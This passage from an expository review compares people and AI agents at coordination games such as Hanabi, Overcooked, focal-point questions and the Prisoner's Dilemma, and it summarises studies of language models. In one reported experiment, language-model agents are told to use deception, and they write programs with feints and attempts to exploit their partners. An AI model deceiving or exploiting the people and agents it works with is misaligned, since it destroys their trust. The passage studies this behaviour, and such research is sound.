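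Fukushima and colleagues also analysed 2,035 older games in which people played with one of three rule-based agents. Going by literal information alone, 38% to 41% of people's plays should have failed, whichever agent they played with. With Outer, which gave informative hints without reasoning about intentions, 34.4% failed. With one of the two agents that chose hints by reasoning about intentions, only 14.4% failed. Two participants made more than half of the plays, but the contrast with Outer also appeared when the researchers compared the same person's games with different agents. So people's success at inferring more than a hint literally says depends heavily on whether their partner chooses hints that convey more.

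Language models do worse than specialised agents at Hanabi. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, mostly from 2025, in teams of two to five. The best, including o3, Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people. The models got these scores with a prompt that listed what each player could deduce about the cards. Four of the best models lost 1.2 to 3.7 points on average when they had to track this themselves.

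Mixing different language models did not cause the collapse in scores typical of self-play agents. Teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and mixed teams scored between the two. This is preliminary evidence from one pair of models. Both may rely on ordinary ideas about the game instead of a private code. Language models' scores depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.2 in Ramesh and colleagues' two-player games and 6 in an earlier benchmark they cite. Ramesh and colleagues' rules let a team keep its points after a third failed play, while Dizdarević and colleagues' rules did not.

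### Overcooked with live partners

Zhang and colleagues' own method combines varied kitchens with varied partners. They first train a group of agents by self-play in many computer-generated kitchens. They then train a new agent to work with all of them, including early versions that play badly. The new agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like a moment later, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner.

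In the main test, 73 people recruited online each played six short games, one with each kind of agent. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five. People also rated it as the most adaptable and as less frustrating than the others. It had never trained in the kitchens used for the test, although four of the other five agents had.

The agent appears to use a simple model of its partner. Zhang and colleagues could roughly estimate the partner's skill from the agent's internal state, and the agent adjusted its behaviour to that skill. In one situation, a pot needed one more onion and a nearer pot needed two. The agent tended to finish the first pot itself when its partner was weaker, but to use the nearer pot and leave the last onion to the partner when the partner was skilled. The researchers found that the agent tracked broad skill more than the partner's specific intentions.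 Like the simplified models discussed earlier, this one is useful even though it leaves out most of the partner's thinking.

But nobody in this experiment played with another person, so it can't show whether people are better partners than the agent. Two other studies with live participants also paired people only with agents. *CooT* (2025) had 36 people play with four kinds of agent, and *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) had people play with three. Such experiments can identify which agent works best with people, but they don't measure how well people do with each other for comparison.

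### Language models and focal points

Language models learn from human writing, so they may be able to identify which options stand out to people. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had used with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their main results cover seven Llama 3, Qwen 2 and GPT-oss models from 2024 and 2025. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

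The measure of agreement is the probability that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options. With five options, random choice scores 1 and perfect agreement scores 5.

When told only to pick an option, the models agreed with each other more than people did. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham questions. The first result is not evidence of skill at coordination, since the models were not trying to match anybody. People's answers may be scattered when they choose freely and converge when they try to match, as in the earlier experiment with numbers. A player who agrees with others only because they share the same habits doesn't need to think about the partner, but can't adjust when the partner's habits are different.

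Aharon and colleagues varied how long the two GPT-oss models reasoned, and found that longer reasoning did not help and sometimes made coordination worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list, although the order was random. A simple instruction to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans worked much better, bringing the models up to or above the human level on both sets of questions. The models evidently had the relevant knowledge but did not use it unless prompted.

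Aharon and colleagues also tested a game with some conflict of interest. Two players each say who should get each disk on a board. If they agree about a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. The researchers paired GPT-oss with the recorded choices of students. With the basic prompt, the large and small versions of the model earned almost the same, about 28.5 on average, but the students averaged 32.0 with the large version and only 18.8 with the small one. Measuring only the model's own payoff would have missed this difference.

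### Hi-Lo, stag hunts and repeated games

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 language models on 38 games. Their overall coordination scores were similar, ranging from 0.62 to 0.85. The score combines a stag hunt with other games, so it doesn't show whether a model will take the risk of hunting stag. It doesn't include Hi-Lo, which would reveal as little about how models reason as it does about how people reason.

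The models differed far more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which they played for ten rounds.

| Player | Overall cooperation | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | Below 2.7% |
| People, from earlier experiments | About 37% in games played once | Typically 10% to 20% |

The human figures come from other experiments, with different payoffs and real participants' money or time at stake. The overall figures are especially hard to compare, because a repeated game gives players a reason to cooperate that a single game doesn't. The last round is a better comparison, because players can't punish a defection afterward. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. This is close to the plan experienced people learn, and to the reputation-building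 Kreps and his colleagues described.

Cooperating more can lower a player's score. In Affonso's version of the game, a player who cooperates in the last round gets 0 if the partner defects, while the partner gets 5. A model that keeps cooperating does well with other models that do the same, but would lose that round to Gemini 3 Pro. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that they may just not apply backward reasoning to the game.

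These results also change quickly as companies release new models. Cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Whether language models cooperate more or less than people therefore depends on the model.

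The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes older experiments in which GPT-4 defected permanently after its partner defected once, even if the partner then cooperated. In a repeated game where two players want to match but prefer different options, people typically take turns, but GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round. Prompting it differently improved coordination significantly and made people more likely to believe they were playing with another person.

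### Language models that write readable programs

Language models can also read and write programs, so researchers can use them to test program equilibrium experimentally. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether models can predict what a program will do. They gave models the code of 239 human-written strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates.

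The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. To check that models weren't just recognising names such as "tit for tat", the researchers removed the comments and replaced the strategy names, and o4-mini scored 88.0%. When they replaced every name in the code with meaningless text, it still scored 84.2%. Weaker models improved greatly when told to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for example, rose from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

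This is a yes-or-no question, so always giving the more common answer would be right at least half the time. The question also uses the simplest possible partner, a program that always cooperates without reading anyone's code, so the test leaves out the regress of mutual prediction.

Imperfect prediction can support cooperation, as can the partial detection discussed earlier. If Alice's program predicts Bob's with 88% accuracy and copies the predicted move, Bob expects 1.76 if his program cooperates and 1.24 if it defects. This assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions and that Bob can't cause them. But Bob might try to mislead Alice's program, whereas the people who wrote the 239 strategies weren't trying to mislead a language model.

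The second experiment gave the models a chance to do this. Two agents based on the language model Kimi-K2 each wrote a Python program that could read the other's code. The programs played ten rounds of a game, and then the agents saw the results and each other's code and wrote new programs. Each match lasted ten of these cycles, and the researchers ran every pairing ten times.

One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. Taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2 points, so cooperation means collecting only one's own. The researchers gave the agents one of three goals:

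- maximise their own payoff;
- maximise it without deceiving or exploiting the partner;
- maximise it, using deception where this helps.

Agents of all three types generally earned most when their partner had the cooperative goal. The deceptive and purely selfish agents exploited cooperative partners only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In GPT-4o's classification of the programs' tactics, cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the partner's previous program, while deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints often. One deceptive agent in the Coin Game wrote a program that simulated a greedy reply to each of its possible moves and chose the move with the best result.

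The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards. The agents still reacted to each other by rewriting their programs between cycles. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which needs only the record of past moves. In the Coin Game, they mostly became more complex.

This limits what the experiment can show about readable commitments. Over ten rounds, tit for tat can sustain cooperation even if neither program reads the other. A single-round Prisoner's Dilemma would be a clearer test, because the programs would have no record of play and would have to rely on each other's code.

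Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated how a population of the three types would evolve if types with above-average payoffs became more common. In the Coin Game, the purely selfish type took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative type or the deceptive type. They describe the results as approximate program equilibria. The calculation compares only three types, using their average payoffs, so some other program might do better against the survivors. The selection problem also remains, since the Prisoner's Dilemma had more than one stable result.

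Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, train agents whose strategies are written as ordinary, readable code. Most modern agents are neural networks, and another agent can learn very little about how a network will behave from its millions of numbers. In the new method, a language model reads the partner's code, writes a program to respond to it, and revises the program using its score in the game and tests that check whether the code runs. The agents repeat this process, each responding to a fixed version of the other's program, so neither has to resolve the whole regress of predicting each other at once. Lin and colleagues report that the method solved several simple coordination games and a task in which agents gather food on a grid.

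Responding to a fixed program does not by itself lead to the best outcome, since two programs that always play Lo are still in equilibrium. The result depends on which programs the language model writes first. It may tend to write sensible ones because its training data includes so much about cooperation, but then the training data determines the outcome rather than the method.

### What counts as a stranger

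Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, which may work like a shared culture. If two models choose the same city because it is famous, they are coordinating the way Schelling's respondents did when they chose Grand Central Station. This is a legitimate way to coordinate, but it may not work with a partner who has a different background.

Two copies of one model have much more in common than two people from the same city. A model that always picks the first of five options will match its copy every time if both see the same list, but only a fifth of the time if the lists are shuffled separately. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family matched more often because their answers varied less. Testing identical copies is like pairing people with themselves, so the results are weak evidence about coordination with strangers.

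Models may also have seen these games in training. The Prisoner's Dilemma and tit for tat appear in many textbooks, so a model may repeat a familiar answer without working it out. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's renamed programs reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the structure of a well-known strategy stays the same. They chose the Coin Game partly because its strategies are less familiar, and cooperative agents did worse there. The models may have had less to copy, or good strategies for moving around a grid may be harder to write as programs. Human participants can have the same advantage if they have studied these games in class.

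With these cautions, people are clearly better at using indirect hints in Hanabi, and they did better than the tested models on the Nottingham questions until the prompt mentioned culture. Both advantages depend on conventions or associations that people learned from each other. Machines get higher Hanabi scores than people when their partners were trained by the same method. With unfamiliar partners who play like experienced people, the best agent in the 2025 comparison was still slightly behind, though its training included no human games.

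Several other tasks lack a fair comparison. The Overcooked studies include no pairs of people, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not ask human programmers to predict the same strategies or write competing programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the human figures come from different experiments. A fair test would give people and machines the same game, payoffs and unfamiliar partners, some human and some artificial. It would also need partners from more than one background, because two people who learned Hanabi from different communities might misread each other's hints as two self-play agents do.
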